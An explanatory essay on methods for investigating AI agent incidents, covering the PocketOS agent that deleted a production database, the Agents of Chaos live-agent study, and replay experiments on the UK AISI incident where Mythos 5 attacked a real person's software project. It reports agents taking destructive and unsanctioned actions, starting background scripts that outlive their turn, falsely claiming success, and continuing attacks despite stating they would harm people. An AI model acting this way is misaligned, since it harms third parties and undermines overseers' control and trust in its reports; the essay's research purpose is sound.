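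Another weakness of the PocketOS agent's confession is that its prompt may have suggested the explanation it gave. The confession opens by quoting an instruction never to guess, then admits to having guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. With that rule in its prompt and the deletion in its transcript, the model had an obvious fault to confess. Crane presents the confession as "the agent on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* is more careful, and warns readers that some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

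Some parts of a confession, such as which command ran and which rules were in the prompt, are easy to verify, but the agent's assumption about staging is harder to check. Reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, because the model processes that text before generating its next step, though Crane's post quotes none. Another test would be to give a different model the same transcript and ask why "it" deleted the data. If that model also produced a confession to guessing, this would show that a model can write one from the transcript alone, without access to the first model's reasons.

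It can also be hard to tell whether an agent ignored an order or its scaffold failed to enforce it. Crane cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed an instruction not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the failure to a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict what an agent can do.

### Agents in a live laboratory

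Researchers can see more when they run the agents themselves. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, along with a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one series of tests, a researcher tried to trap an agent called Ash in an endless task. The researcher first told Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to keep updating a file and watch whether it went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that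 would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

The agent wrote the loops in these scripts itself, unlike the unbounded loops that developers write into a scaffold. A limit on the agent's steps wouldn't have stopped the scripts, because they kept running after its turn ended.

In the last test, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They kept going for at least nine days. They were following instructions, so this is weak evidence of unjustified persistence. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, a small fraction of the limit for one hacking attempt in the joint testing exercise.

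The event that inspired these tests shows how easily people misread an incident. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues also recorded a false report of success. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It then claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash did pause for confirmation, but the person who replied had no authority over the account. Requiring an agent to ask first might have saved the PocketOS database, but such a rule also needs a check that the person who replies has the authority to approve the action.

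In another case, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then responded to the next message. The researchers note that Ash had no way to mute the channel, and the scaffold called the model whenever someone wrote. Someone who read only the transcript could mistake this for the model failing to do what it said it would.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting. It doesn't estimate how often they happen, and the researchers say this wasn't their aim.

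### Turning an incident into an experiment

Collecting more incidents wouldn't separate the causes, partly because similar headlines can describe different failures. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point about several 2026 tests in which agents reached real outside systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its tests on purpose.

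Replay gets more out of a single incident. Researchers proceed in four steps:

1. They cut the log just before the action they want to explain.
2. They give the model the text it had at that point, or a summary of it, with one fact changed.
3. They let it continue with simulated tools, so that it can do no harm.
4. They repeat this many times with and without the change, because the same model can act differently on the same text.

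For instance, a replay of the PocketOS run could label the volume as production data. If the agent then left the volume alone, missing information would be a likely cause of the original deletion. If it still deleted the volume, that explanation would look much weaker.

### Facts that changed the answers and left the actions alone

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and used fake accounts to pressure that person. The model described its target as simulated. AISI reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

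The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that AISI said this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

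Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They condensed the conversation up to that point into a summary, using the test's standard method. The summary misleadingly called real people "personas", so they made that wording neutral in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the target was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times. Separately, they asked the model about the situation.

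With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every run, counting preparation of a further step as continuing. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning. The other 22 are better evidence about the cause, because they show that the model took in the summary and was able to stop. It could also work out what the clarifications meant when asked, so inability is an unlikely explanation. The attack could also continue without the misleading word "personas". The original log couldn't have supported either conclusion, because it shows only what the model did once, with the information it had then.

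But answering a question correctly is easier than raising it during a task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model may never have connected the facts in its summary with what it was doing. That would be a failure to use knowledge it had, and the replay can't show whether training caused it.

The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. When asked whether the target was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from the same company. It often inferred that the person must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid arguments pointed towards a simulation.

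That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the target was real, so a model arguing that it was real had sound arguments available. A replay with a simulated target would show whether models also make bad arguments for the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may have favoured such reasoning because it helps models complete tasks, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect. Replaying the incident with checkpoints from several stages of training would test this more directly.

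The replay also didn't vary some possible causes. Every run began with the plan well under way, so the results measure how hard the model was to stop at that point. It might have been easier to stop earlier. The researchers didn't report any runs with a solvable version of the original task, which would have tested how much the faulty setup contributed.

Other models showed the same pattern as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answer and action depended on the question. Three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

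Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might go further where the obstacles are smaller.

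GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. Its actions still exceeded the task's limits, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. Simulated tools make replay safe, but the results will become harder to apply to real incidents as models get better at recognising such tools.
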